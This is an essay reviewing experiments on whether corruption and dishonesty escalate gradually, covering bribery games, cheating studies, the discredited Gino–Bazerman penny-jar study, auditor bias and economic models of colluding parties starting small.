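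If a share p of people take the first step and a share q of those take the second, the gradual route leads a share p × q of people to severe bribery. The abrupt route leads more people there whenever the share who would take the direct offer is larger than p × q. In the example, only 50 people gave the banquet, so the gradual route could not have reached the abrupt route's 60 even if all 50 had gone on to severe bribery.

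If 90 per cent of people continue at each step towards a bribe, 59 per cent complete five steps and only 35 per cent complete ten. Gradual escalation can therefore lead fewer people to bribe than a single leap would, even when most people continue at every step.

It is tempting to look only at the people who started. Eighty per cent of them gave the holiday, compared with 60 per cent of those who could give it directly, so the banquet seems to have made them more willing. But people who give a banquet were probably more willing to bribe from the start. The same figures could come from two quite different groups:

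- Suppose 60 of the 100 people on the gradual route would have given the holiday if they could have done so directly. Forty-five of them give the banquet, as do 5 of the other 40. So 45 of the 50 starters would have given the holiday anyway, but only 40 do. The banquet has put some people off.
- Suppose instead that the banquet appeals equally to everyone, so that 30 of the willing 60 give it and 20 of the unwilling 40. Only 30 of the 50 starters would have given the holiday directly, yet 40 do. The banquet has won over at least 10 people.

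Randomly assigning people to a route cannot distinguish these cases, because those on the gradual route still choose whether to give the banquet. A better experiment would let a random half of the participants give the banquet, then let everyone give the holiday, including those who had chosen not to give the banquet. Any advantage from the banquet would have to expire before the second choice, so that the holiday was worth the same to both halves.

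Suppose 65 per cent of players with the banquet option then gave the holiday, compared with 60 per cent of those without it. The option would have raised severe bribery by 5 percentage points. If half of the players with the option used it, and refusing it had no effect, then giving the banquet would have raised the rate by 10 points among those who gave it. A researcher could avoid assuming that refusal has no effect by having the computer give banquets on behalf of randomly chosen players. But those players would have nothing to excuse, because they did not choose to give the banquet, and both theories are about excuses.

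### Who counts as having taken the gradual route?

The abstract of the 2017 paper compares people who could give the severe bribe directly with people who "had previously engaged in minor forms of corruption". Read literally, the second group excludes anyone who refused the banquet. Scientific American describes the test as a comparison of which condition produced more large bribes, which would include everyone. The second reading seems more likely because it preserves the random assignment, but the two descriptions do not establish which is correct.

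The two readings lead to very different conclusions, as illustrative rates of 60 per cent on the abrupt route and 24 per cent on the gradual one show. If the 24 per cent is a share of everyone on the gradual route, perhaps 40 per cent gave the banquet and 60 per cent of those went on to give the holiday. Those who gave the banquet would then have been as likely to give the holiday as people on the abrupt route, and the whole difference would come from those who never gave the banquet. If the 24 per cent is a share only of those who gave the banquet, people who had already shown themselves willing to bribe were much less likely to give the holiday than people on the abrupt route, who had given nothing before. That would be strong evidence that a small bribe can discourage people from giving a large one.

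The figures in the 2015 paper allow both comparisons. Köbis and colleagues were studying whether people bribe more when they think bribery is common, but they happened to give one group of students a two-step game and another group a direct one. The paper does not give the number who chose the holiday in the direct game, but its test statistics imply that 66 of the 119 did.

| | Two-step game | Direct game |
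|---|---|---|
| Gave the banquet | 42 of 66 (64%) | No banquet |
| Gave the holiday, among those who could | 22 of 42 (52%) | 66 of 119 (55%) |
| Gave the holiday, among all players | 22 of 66 (33%) | 66 of 119 (55%) |

The odds of severe bribery were about 2.5 times as high in the direct game when all players were counted, but there was almost no difference among players who had the chance to give the holiday. The overall difference in these data came almost entirely from the 24 students who refused the banquet and so, under the rules, had no chance to give the holiday.

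This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody randomly assigned students between the two games and the groups differed in average age (27 and 22). Students may also have been more reluctant than the 52 per cent suggests. If those who gave the banquet were keener than average to bribe, they should have given the holiday more often than students in the direct game, but they did not. Perhaps they found a second bribe hard to excuse or were content with half of the ties.

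On either reading, the 2017 experiments show that many people will pay a severe bribe without paying a smaller one first. This refutes the claim that serious corruption always begins small, but not the claim that small steps make large ones more likely.

### When the participant is the official

The students in most of these experiments played the company offering the bribe, but the inspector at the meat plant is on the receiving side. The two sides can behave quite differently. *When and Why Contexts Predict Unethical Behavior* describes another laboratory game in which players in the briber's role attempted a bribe 37 per cent of the time, while players who allocated the resources broke the rules only 14 per cent of the time. *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* notes that few studies have examined both sides and that the two may have different motives.

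Vranka and Bahník (2018), in *Predictors of Bribe-Taking*, put participants in the official's position without telling them to play a role. Participants sorted 100 moving objects by colour and earned a small fixed wage for each one. A charity began with 2,000 points and lost 200 whenever a participant sorted an object wrongly. About a fifth of the objects carried a number, and participants could earn that many extra points by sorting the object by shape instead. When this broke the colour rule, the extra points amounted to a bribe that participants could take only at the charity's expense.

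Participants took 15.1 per cent of these harmful bribes, and 39 per cent of participants never sorted anything by the wrong colour. Larger bribes succeeded more often. They also made people hesitate longer, even those who never took a harmful bribe, which suggests that large offers tempted people who refused them.

Armantier and Boly (2011), in *A controlled field experiment on corruption*, found a similar effect of bribe size outside the laboratory. They hired people to grade papers and had someone offer them a bribe for a better grade. The graders responded more favourably to larger bribes.

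This result can be reconciled with the Munich experiment, in which larger gifts were, if anything, less effective. In the sorting task, people got the bribe only if they broke the rule, so a larger bribe gave them more financial reason to break it. The Munich decision makers kept the gift whatever they bought, so its size gave them no financial reason to favour the giver. A plant manager who wants to buy a particular decision therefore has reason to offer more, but spending more may not help him if he is relying on gratitude.

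None of this shows whether small bribes prepare people for large ones. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2017 experiments, but *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task* (Bahník and Vranka, 2022) comes close to testing the question from the official's side. The researchers randomly assigned 297 people to three versions of the sorting task, now with 200 shapes. One group was offered small bribes in the first half and large ones in the second, another was offered the large bribes first, and a control group was offered all sizes throughout. The small bribes were worth roughly 13 to 39 US cents and the large ones 52 to 78 cents.

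This design avoids the main problem with the auction game, because people who refused the small bribes still got the large offers. Bahník and Vranka were looking for moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well then feel entitled to behave badly. Someone who had turned down several small bribes might feel free to take a large one. The same comparison is also relevant to the slippery slope, since either effect would lead people to take more large bribes after starting with small ones.

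Bahník and Vranka found no evidence of a slippery slope. In the control group, people took large bribes 7.1 percentage points more often than small ones. Among those who started with small bribes, the gap was only 2.2 points. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.080), but a slippery slope would have made the second gap larger, not smaller. Bahník and Vranka suggest that people who began with small bribes may have learned to refuse, and kept refusing when the offers improved.

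People were also consistent. In the group that started small, the share of bribes a person took in the first half correlated strongly with the share in the second (0.84). In an exploratory analysis of the control group, people were about 8 percentage points more likely to take a bribe if they had taken the previous one. This looks more like habit than escalation, because a larger previous bribe did not strengthen the tendency and, if anything, weakened it. Participants took slightly fewer bribes as the task went on. By contrast, people who played a dice game alone in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lied more over time if their pay depended on one random round, but not if every round counted.

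The experiment has an important limit as a test of the slippery slope: the payments grew, but the charity lost the same 200 points with each bribe. An inspector on the gradual route would begin by overlooking a missing signature and end by passing bad meat. Bahník and Vranka's participants did the equivalent of passing bad meat from the start, for increasing payments.

### What a briber in the game never has to fear

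In the auction game, bribing the official with a holiday always secured the promised advantage and carried no risk of prison, so players had no need to test the official first, as a plant manager might by offering a coffee. Someone who offers a large bribe at once in the game might therefore build up to one gradually at the plant, even if Köbis and colleagues are right that one bribe is easier on the conscience than two.

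A critique of the 2017 experiments in The Conversation makes a related point about risk. It also argues that a banquet and a holiday can pass for ordinary corporate hospitality, and that fewer students might have gone straight to the severe bribe if it had been £25,000 in a secret Swiss bank account. The criticism has some force, although participants did recognise the holiday as the less moral choice.

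Time may matter just as much. The critique's author had interviewed people convicted of taking bribes, including a politician whom a briber groomed for months before he gave in. In the auction game, the banquet and the holiday came in a single session, and the student had no chance to get to know the official. Köbis told the Association for Psychological Science that people may be especially reluctant to repeat a corrupt act when the decisions follow one another quickly. An inspector who accepted lunch a year ago may no longer think of it as a favour, but a student who has just excused a banquet would still remember it when offered the holiday minutes later.

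## Does a person's own wrongdoing grow with repetition?

Escalation, the growth of a person's own offences, does not require someone giving gifts or favours. Psychologists have studied it by giving people repeated chances to cheat for money, usually in private. Cheating grew in some experiments but not in others, and how the experimenters paid people may have affected the results.

### Why one wrong might lead to a worse one

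The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes how people excuse their own wrongdoing, for example by deciding that someone else was really responsible. In PRWeb's *Small Ethical Lapses Lead to Slippery Slope, Study Shows* (2014), the researcher Lisa Ordóñez gives the examples "No one got hurt" and "Everyone does it". An excuse that has worked once can be used again, perhaps for something slightly worse. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, summarise Bandura's later view that offences become more serious as self-reproach fades. Eventually people can do with little distress what they once thought unacceptable.

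The discomfort of doing wrong might also fade without the person making any excuse. People react less strongly to an unpleasant picture each time they see it, and they may get used to their own lies in the same way. If a £5 lie comes to feel no worse than a £2 lie once did, someone who limits their lies to what feels tolerable will tell bigger ones. Discomfort does seem to hold people back. In a 1964 experiment by Schachter and Latané, students who responded to a drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat in an exam as students who took a placebo.

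People also like to act consistently. An inspector who passed a batch last week cannot condemn a similar one today without admitting, at least to herself, that she was wrong last week. By itself, this predicts that she will keep passing similar batches, but not that she will do something worse.

Her standard could also shift, as the Vermeer experts' did, if she judges each batch against the last one she passed. This requires the batches to get gradually worse, because repeatedly passing equally bad ones gives her no reason to lower her standard further.

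Much of the evidence on consistency comes from the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request first to win agreement to a larger one. In 1966 Freedman and Fraser telephoned Californian housewives and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes listing household products. About 22 per cent agreed when this was the first request, compared with about 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions about soap on the telephone some days earlier. Later studies found a much weaker effect on average, and a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues concluded that many had found no effect. These requests were also innocent, and people may be less willing to be consistent if the larger request is to do something wrong.

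Other forces, including guilt, push people back towards honesty. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* calls the evidence for a slippery slope mixed, and notes that one lapse leads some people to behave worse but others to make up for it with good deeds. Wu and colleagues draw on moral balance theory, which holds that people tolerate a moderate amount of dishonesty in themselves and correct their behaviour if they stray too far.

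Fear of detection also restrains people. If each doubtful batch has a 2 per cent chance of being detected, an inspector who passes 50 of them has a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once. But the fiftieth batch is no riskier than the first, and if nobody noticed the other 49, she may conclude that nobody is checking. Many cheating experiments largely remove this fear by leading participants to believe that nobody can check their answers, so the results may overstate how far people would go at work.

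### Rising rewards for cheating

In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and Christian tested whether gradually increasing temptation makes people cheat more. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of their four studies. Seventy-three students solved maths problems in three rounds, checked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope of cash. The researchers later used hidden codes on the worksheets to identify who had cheated.

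One group could take $0.25 for each correct answer in the first round, $1.00 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per answer in the third. The remaining students earned $2.50 per answer throughout, so everyone faced the same temptation in the final round.

*How Unethical Behavior Becomes Habit* (Gino, Ordóñez and Welsh, 2014) reports that 60 per cent of the gradual group cheated in that round, compared with about 30 per cent of the abrupt group. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference is around seven people. Half of the gradual group had already cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, so the share who cheated grew by only 10 percentage points.

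The students who earned $2.50 throughout had as many chances to cheat as the gradual group, and for more money. Yet the gradual group cheated at twice the rate of either other group, so repetition alone does not explain the result. Perhaps more people start cheating when the sum is small enough to excuse, and people then tend to continue as they began, whether honestly or not.

Welsh and colleagues attribute the effect to moral disengagement. They tested this explanation in another of the studies, which Reeck and Ariely describe. Ninety-two people spent 50 rounds judging which side of a screen had more dots, and in some rounds they could earn more by giving the wrong answer. These chances to cheat either became gradually more frequent or appeared only in the last five rounds. Just before those five rounds, participants said how far they agreed with excuses, such as that choosing the wrong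 side is all right if you have a good reason.

People in the gradual group made more excuses and also cheated more at the end. In a mediation test, the difference in excuses could account statistically for at least part of the difference in cheating. But the researchers randomly assigned people to gradual or abrupt temptation, not to making excuses. By the time of the questionnaire, some of the gradual group had already cheated and had something to excuse, whereas the abrupt group had not yet had the chance to cheat. The gradual group might well have made more excuses even if excuses have no effect on later cheating.

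The researchers also reduced cheating in the final period by encouraging what psychologists call a prevention focus, a state of watchfulness for what might go wrong. Participants completed words such as "secure" and "vigilance", then wrote about an outcome they wanted to avoid and how they would avoid it. The researchers argue that vigilance stops people from making excuses. The exercise might also just remind people that they could get caught, in which case it would have less effect on an inspector who knows that nobody audits her.

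### Lies about jars of pennies

Garrett, Lazzaro, Ariely and Sharot (2016) found that wrongdoing grew with repetition even when the payment rules stayed the same. Participants looked at photographs of glass jars of pennies and advised a partner, played by an actor, who had a poorer view, on how much money each jar held. Participants believed the partner thought accurate estimates would earn them both more, but the experimenters had privately told participants that the rules would vary.

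In one block of 60 jars, the adviser earned more the further the partner overestimated, at the partner's expense. In another, both earned more from overestimates. In a third, overestimates benefited the partner but cost the adviser money. The experimenters measured each lie by comparing the advice with what the adviser had said about the same jar when accuracy earned both the most.

The jars held between £15 and £35. Advisers exaggerated by about £7 on average when this hurt the partner and by about £13 when both gained, but hardly at all when it cost the adviser money. Their exaggerations grew over the 60 jars in both blocks where they stood to gain. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016), a commentary on the experiment, describes the increase as small. Participants received no feedback, so they could not learn which lies paid best. In a follow-up with 25 people, lies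 that benefited only the adviser also grew, but lies that benefited only the partner showed no significant growth.

Of the 55 people in the main experiment, 25 did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers focused on the amygdala, a region that responds to emotional events. A lie of a given size produced a weaker signal there late in a block than early on. A larger drop in the signal per pound of lying from one jar to the next tended to be followed by a larger increase in the size of the lie. This is consistent with people lying more as the discomfort fades.

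But the scans do not show what participants felt. The amygdala can respond to pleasant events as well as unpleasant ones, and Engelmann and Fehr call for firmer evidence of the link with emotion, such as measurements of bodily arousal while people lie. Nobody manipulated the signal, so a drop before a bigger lie may not have caused that lie. Even if the signal does reflect discomfort, that discomfort could be fear of discovery rather than guilt. This matters for prevention because surprise audits can keep an inspector afraid of discovery but may do little to restore her guilt.

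### When does cheating become constant?

Reeck and Ariely looked for the point at which people cheat at every opportunity. Three of their six experiments were new, and the rest reanalysed existing data, including data from the penny experiment and the dots study by Welsh and colleagues. Ariely also co-wrote the penny paper, so the evidence for escalation is less independent than the number of papers suggests.

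In the pilot, 36 students judged which side of 100 dot patterns had more dots. They earned 5 cents each time they answered right and half a cent each time they answered left, whether or not the answer was correct. The left side had more dots in 52 of the patterns, so on those trials an honest answer earned less. Reeck and Ariely counted someone as a continuous cheat if she gave the better-paid answer on an unbroken run of those trials that included at least the last tenth. Of the 36 students, 19 became continuous cheats. Their runs began on average around trial 41, though one began as early as the third trial. In the second experiment, only 15 of 78 participants became continuous cheats.

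A person can meet the definition without cheating more over time. Someone who decides at the outset to press the better-paid key every time will meet it, and in two of the experiments the earliest run began on the first trial. The last tenth of 52 trials is also only about five, so someone who cheats at a steady rate of 80 per cent has roughly a one in three chance of cheating five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), though the trials in between reduce the chance a little.

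However, many people in the pilot do seem to have changed. Those who ended up cheating continuously had cheated 29 per cent of the time before their unbroken runs began, not much more than the 23 per cent for everyone else. At that rate, cheating five times in a row would be very rare. In the second experiment the figures were 47 and 18 per cent, so the continuous cheats were already less honest than the others before their runs began.

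It is less clear that their consciences had changed. Once the runs began, students in the pilot took 0.39 seconds to answer when honesty cost them money, down from 0.66. Reeck and Ariely take this as a sign that the students had stopped deliberating and morally disengaged. But people would also speed up if they had worked out that the experimenter never penalised a wrong answer, or if they were bored with the dots and just pressed the key that paid.

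In the reanalysis of the penny experiment, 8 per cent of participants met the definition even in the block where overestimating cost them money, which gives some idea of how much inattention could explain. The figure was 52 per cent when they gained at the partner's expense, so inattention alone cannot account for most of the cases, but inattention combined with a reward might.

Reeck and Ariely also found a simple way to reduce continuous cheating. In their third experiment, 45 per cent of those who saw a running total of their earnings became continuous cheats, compared with 10 per cent of those who instead saw how many times they had answered left and right. The counts might have made them feel guilty or merely regained their attention. Either way, it may be worth showing an inspector how many batches she has passed from each plant.

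In this experiment, the continuous cheats rated their own behaviour as less ethical than other participants rated theirs. This fits moral disengagement poorly, because people who had successfully excused themselves should have thought they had done little wrong. However, the cheats also expected to feel less ashamed than other participants did if they stole a pack of paper from work.

The reanalysis of the dots study comes closest to showing that gradual change causes continuous cheating. About 26 per cent of the gradual group met the definition of continuous cheating, compared with 6.5 per cent of the abrupt group, or 12 people against 3 if the groups were the same size. But the gradual group had more chances to cheat, and therefore more time to learn that cheating had no consequences. Moral disengagement again accounted statistically for part of the difference, but all the continuous cheats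 had begun their unbroken runs by trial 42, before they answered the questions about excuses. The excuses may therefore have followed the cheating they are supposed to explain.

### Experiments in which cheating did not grow

Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, found no significant growth in lying in any of three experiments. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result while memorising strings of letters. They believed that higher numbers would earn them more. Honest reports would average about 3.5. In the first experiment, 40 people reported an average of 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, a fall that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Reports did not change significantly in the other two experiments. Memorising letters may have masked some growth, because in two of the experiments people lied less when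 they had more letters to remember.

Effron, Bryan and Murnighan (2015) found that people cheated more when they thought they had reached their last chance. According to Reeck and Ariely, the likely motive was to avoid regretting a missed opportunity. This effect could therefore look like escalation in an experiment that compares only the first and last rounds. It doesn't explain the difference between the groups in the maths experiment, since all the students had the same final round, but it may explain the rise from 50 to 60 per cent within the gradual group. If inspectors behave the same way, they may be most tempted just before a transfer or retirement.

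Effron's participants earned money in every round, whereas those in the penny experiment expected payment for only one, chosen at random. Wu and colleagues suspected that this was why the two studies disagreed. Their dice game supports that explanation, because its results differed between the two payment schemes in the same way. But Reis and colleagues compared the same schemes in their second experiment and found no significant growth in dishonesty under either.

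Wu and colleagues then tested whether satisfaction with pay could explain the difference. In their second study, 130 students played 20 rounds and earned money in each, and half also received a basic fee of 8 yuan. Students without the fee were less satisfied and told an average of 3.4 lies, compared with 1.5 for those who received it. Lying increased over the rounds among students without the fee, while among those with the fee it rose and then fell, before jumping in the last round.

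A regression on the totals for each round found that these trends differed, but a model of individual participants' choices did not (p = 0.486). The third study set the basic fee at either 10 or 60 per cent of what each student had called ideal pay. Both analyses of that study found that the trends differed, with lying growing only in the low-fee group.

A study with a rigged slot machine, which Reeck and Ariely reanalysed, suggests the same. Participants played the machine before each of four rounds of the dots task. The share of continuous cheats rose from 38 per cent in the first round to 66 per cent in the fourth among those who always lost, but only from 19 to 26 per cent among those who always won. People who feel short-changed may therefore be more likely to escalate. But dissatisfaction cannot be the whole explanation, because the abrupt group in the maths experiment earned nothing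 for two rounds and still cheated less than the gradual group.

### From solitary cheating to the overseer

A difference in design may partly explain why the maths experiment seems to contradict the bribery game of Köbis and colleagues, in which the abrupt route led more people to severe corruption. All the maths students reached the $2.50 round, including those who had been honest until then, whereas players who refused the banquet may have had no chance to give the holiday. If the maths experiment had excluded honest students in the same way, half of the gradual group would have dropped out after the first round. At most 50 per cent of the group could then have cheated in the last round, and its cheating rate would have exceeded the abrupt group's by at most 20 percentage points instead of 30.

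The steps also differed in kind. A student who overclaims for 25 cents and later for $2.50 does the same thing twice and can use the same excuse, but accepting the banquet and accepting the holiday may require different excuses.

Most of the cheating experiments involved small sums and many similar decisions in quick succession. Reeck and Ariely suspect that people are less likely to slide into continuous cheating if their offences are further apart or differ in kind, because each then seems like a separate event. If so, the results are more relevant to someone who approves hundreds of routine items in an afternoon than to an inspector who makes one important decision a year.

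An overseer also has a partner, who can influence how quickly the temptation grows, as the researchers did in the maths experiment. A plant manager could do the same to an inspector. The penny experiment suggests that the inspector may distort the truth more if they both gain. But lies that helped only the partner did not grow significantly, so an inspector who is lenient purely out of kindness may not become more lenient until she gets something in return.

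An inspector who accepts a coffee may have broken no rule. If so, she has nothing to excuse and little to feel guilty about, so moral disengagement and fading discomfort cannot begin until she first slants a report. Her sense of what is normal could shift earlier, while the favours are still innocent. Her wish to be consistent could also start to influence her then, so the foot-in-the-door technique may be a closer parallel than solitary cheating. But that technique works by getting people to do a small favour, not accept one, so a manager who wanted to use it would do better to ask the inspector to start her visit half an hour late than to bring her a coffee.

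## Do overseers overlook wrongdoing that worsens gradually?

An overseer can come to tolerate gradual wrongdoing without accepting gifts or cheating. This could happen to anyone who approves another party's work item by item, including a user who approves an AI agent's actions. For about 15 years the main evidence for this was *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), in which participants approved inflated figures more often if the inflation had grown gradually than if it had appeared suddenly. That evidence no longer holds up, because a repeat of one of the paper's studies did not confirm the result and Bazerman no longer stands by the claims.

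### Forty cents at a time

Gino and Bazerman asked readers to imagine an accountant who audits a large and valuable client. In one version, the client's accounts are clean for three years and break the law in places in the fourth. In the other, they are clean for one year, stretch the rules a little further in each of the next two, and break the law in the same places in the fourth. They expected the accountant to be much more willing to sign the accounts in the second version. One reason was that people judge a new act against the last one they accepted, as the Vermeer experts did. Another was that people can miss slow changes even while looking straight at them, as the psychologist Daniel Simons had found with pictures.

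The first study had 76 participants, mostly students. They looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each shown with an estimate of the amount, and approved or rejected the estimate. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount. Half of them saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then estimates of about $14 from round 11. For the other half, the estimate rose by 40 cents a round until it reached $14 in round 11. Both groups saw identical estimates from then until round 16.

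The payments imitated an auditor's conflict of interest. An approver earned 4 per cent of any estimate she approved and nothing if she rejected it. There was a 10 per cent chance of a check, and she lost $5 if it showed that she had approved an estimate that was more than 10 per cent out. If she knew that the jar held $10, approving a $14 estimate earned her 56 cents and cost her an average of 50 cents in fines. She stood to gain only 6 cents by lying, so she had little financial reason to decide either way.

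The table gives the approval rates that Gino and Bazerman published for the $14 estimates. They are of historical interest only.

| Study | How approvers earned money | Gradual rise | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Commission, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| Second (rounds 11 and 12 only) | Commission, with a risk of a fine | 43% | 12% |
| Third | Commission, with a risk of a fine | 56% | 32% |
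| Third | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| Fourth | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

Gino and Bazerman argued that approvers in the gradual groups partly failed to notice what was happening. In the third study, those approvers took 5.6 seconds on average to decide, compared with 7.4 for the others. They were also less likely to complete fragments such as "CH _ _ _" as words like "cheat", which Gino and Bazerman took as a sign that the approvers were thinking less about ethics.

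Even if the figures had held up, they would not have shown that participants were fooled. After round 12 of the second study, participants estimated the amounts themselves instead of approving estimates. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14, and the other group's averaged $10.23. Someone who believes a jar holds $11.14 should still reject an estimate of $14, which is 26 per cent higher. Gino and Bazerman accepted that participants had not come to fully believe the estimates they were shown.

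The design also did not separate tolerance of someone else's wrongdoing from growth in the approver's own cheating. The gradual estimates were more than 10 per cent too high from round 4 onwards, so an approver in that group could have signed seven false statements before round 11. By then she might have been making excuses for her earlier approvals or trying to be consistent with them, whereas an approver in the other group had been offered nothing false to sign. An experiment on tolerance alone would need participants who watch the estimates rise without approving any, and who make their first decision at $14.

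### What became of the study

In February 2025 Bazerman, Gino's only co-author on the paper, wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from it and that the replication had not confirmed the original results. He said he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He had never had the raw data for any of the four studies and lacked the data needed to reproduce the published results.

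Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation into other papers, which were published between 2012 and 2020 (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Gino denies misconduct. A federal judge ruled for Harvard in her lawsuit in November 2026 but did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*).

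The failed replication is a reason not to rely on the 2009 paper, however that dispute is resolved. An honest experiment can produce a result that later ones fail to repeat, particularly if it has only 38 people in each group. The replication covered only one of the paper's four studies, but all four used nearly the same task and came from the same research team, so a failure to replicate a representative one also counts against the other three.

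A failed replication does not prove that people notice gradual wrongdoing as readily as sudden wrongdoing. Simons's evidence that people can miss slow changes in photographs, for example, does not depend on the penny-jar experiment. But that evidence may not apply to auditors, who usually have last year's figures in writing and can compare them with this year's.

### Might some overseers be more tolerant than others?

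Gradual change may affect some approvers more than others. Bodenschatz and Walkowitz (2021), in *Slipping on Stereotypes*, studied gender effects in the erosion of ethical behaviour. Gender might matter if, for example, an approver expects one sex to be more honest and so takes longer to suspect gradual wrongdoing by its members.

Differences between subgroups are easy to misread. Suppose an experiment with 640 approvers found no overall difference between a gradual rise and a sudden jump, but found that the gradual rise made approvers more lenient in some pairings of men and women and stricter in others. With 320 approvers in each condition, chance would seldom shift the overall gap by more than 8 percentage points. An effect as large as the 28 points in the first penny-jar study would be very hard to miss, but a weak general tendency could go undetected.

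The opposite effects would be harder to interpret. If real, they could cancel out and leave an average near zero. The lack of an overall difference would then apply only to the mix of people in the experiment, and a workforce with a different mix might show a difference.

But small groups also produce misleading differences. Pairing a male or female approver with a male or female estimator gives four combinations, and each needs a gradual and a sudden version, which makes eight groups of about 80 people. For a single yes-or-no decision, chance can easily produce a gap of 10 points between two groups of that size, and occasionally one of more than 15. If a researcher tests all four pairings at the usual 5 per cent threshold and no effect exists, there is about a 19 per cent chance that at least one result will be statistically significant. Two false positives in opposite directions would be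 less likely, so a finding of opposite effects would be somewhat more credible.

Showing that the pattern is real would take a new experiment that predicted the direction of the effect for each pairing in advance. A plausible story about stereotypes would not be enough, because people can find one for almost any pattern. Until someone ran that experiment, the pattern would be a poor basis for deciding who should inspect whom.

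### Auditors who drift without choosing to

An auditor may also become lenient when nothing about the client's conduct has changed. In 2006 Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman called this moral seduction, in a paper prompted by the accounting scandals of the time. Companies pay their auditors and can replace them, so an auditor who objects too often may lose the client. On this theory, the conflict of interest biases a long series of small judgements, most of which the auditor makes in good faith, and seldom leads to a decision to cheat.

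Suppose an auditor has to judge whether a customer will pay a large debt to her client. The evidence is mixed, and the client would like her to say yes. She finds the reasons for saying yes slightly more persuasive than she would if she worked for someone else. The next year the debt is still unpaid, and writing it off would mean admitting that she was probably wrong the first time. After several such years she may be signing accounts that a new auditor would reject, while still thinking of herself as independent.

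This is not collusion in the ordinary sense, because the auditor has no understanding with the client, even an unspoken one. But the principal may lose just as much, and the remedies differ. The threat of prison should deter an auditor who knows she is selling her signature, but it will have less effect on one who thinks her judgement is sound. Removing the interest itself would help more in her case, for example with a fixed contract that the client cannot end early.

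Some of the evidence comes from professional auditors, not from the penny jars. In 2002 Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment in which 139 auditors from a large accounting firm each judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company that had prepared the accounts was their client, and the rest imagined that they worked for another business dealing with it. The first group were about 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, so even an imaginary relationship was enough to influence them.

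The experiment does not show whether the auditors were aware of the influence. Some may have given the answer they thought was expected of a company's own auditor. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman addressed this in a 2010 paper, using participants who were not professionals. The participants valued a company on behalf of one side in a sale, and also gave private valuations for which they were paid for accuracy. The private valuations still favoured their own side, which suggests that the participants believed what they were saying.

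There is reasonable evidence that working for someone biases judgement, and some evidence that people do not notice the bias in themselves. Neither experiment followed a real relationship over several years, so the claim that the bias deepens with time rests mostly on argument. If an auditor is as lenient on her first day as she will ever be, moral seduction is not a slippery slope, and replacing her every few years would achieve little, because her successor would have the same client to please.

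An auditor can also miss gradual errors because of how she measures them, without any psychological cause. Suppose a company overstates its inventory by a further $1 million every year, and its auditor ignores errors below $2.5 million as too small to matter. If she counts only the error added in the current year, she will find $1 million each time and never object. If she compares the balance sheet with the true value of the inventory, she will object in the third year, when the total reaches $3 million. Practice varied until 2006, when the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told companies to measure errors both ways. An inspector could do much the same by comparing today's floor with both last month's floor and a photograph from her first visit.

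## When does it pay two colluding parties to start small?

A plant manager who does not know whether an inspector would accept a villa as a bribe may have good reason to offer her coffee first. Economists have studied starting small mainly in lawful partnerships, such as those between buyers and suppliers, but much of their reasoning also applies to collusion. Starting small helps the two parties only under certain conditions, and a wholly innocent favour may not meet them.

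### A deal that no court will uphold

An inspector who passes a bad batch in exchange for a promised villa, and never gets it, cannot sue the way a buyer can when a supplier fails to deliver. In *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, the economist Joel Watson (2021) distinguishes external enforcement, by courts and other third parties, from self-enforcement, in which people keep an agreement because it suits each of them to do so. Almost all lawful contracts rely on both, but colluding parties have only self-enforcement unless they know someone who would enforce the deal with violence.

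Suppose the manager pays the inspector every month and she passes his batches. Each month he could take the favour and keep the money. Let C be his gain in a month when both keep to the deal, and B his gain in a month when he cheats. The discount factor δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures what one unit of gain next month is worth to him today. If cheating ends the relationship and leaves him with nothing afterwards, he keeps faith as long as

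C / (1 − δ) ≥ B

The left side is the present value of gaining C every month indefinitely, which is C + δC + δ²C and so on. If C is 2 and B is 10, he cooperates when δ is at least 0.8.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the risk that the relationship will end. Suppose the manager values next month's gains at 0.9 of this month's, but there is a one-in-four chance that the plant will close before then. His δ is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The relationship is then worth only about 6.2 to him, so he cheats. The inspector faces a condition of the same form with her own numbers, and the collusion lasts only if both conditions hold.

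Raising the stakes tenfold multiplies both C and B by ten, so the condition doesn't change. If partners know that it holds for both of them, they gain nothing by starting small. In the model in *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022), such partners do best by starting at the highest stakes. If the condition fails, lowering the stakes doesn't help. The lack of a court is therefore not enough to explain why colluding parties start small, because they must also be unsure of each other.

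### Partners who do not know each other

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a partnership in which each side is unsure of the other's incentives. The two jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. A "good" partner would cooperate if sure the other would too, while a "bad" one will betray sooner or later. Starting with low stakes limits what a good partner can lose to a bad one.

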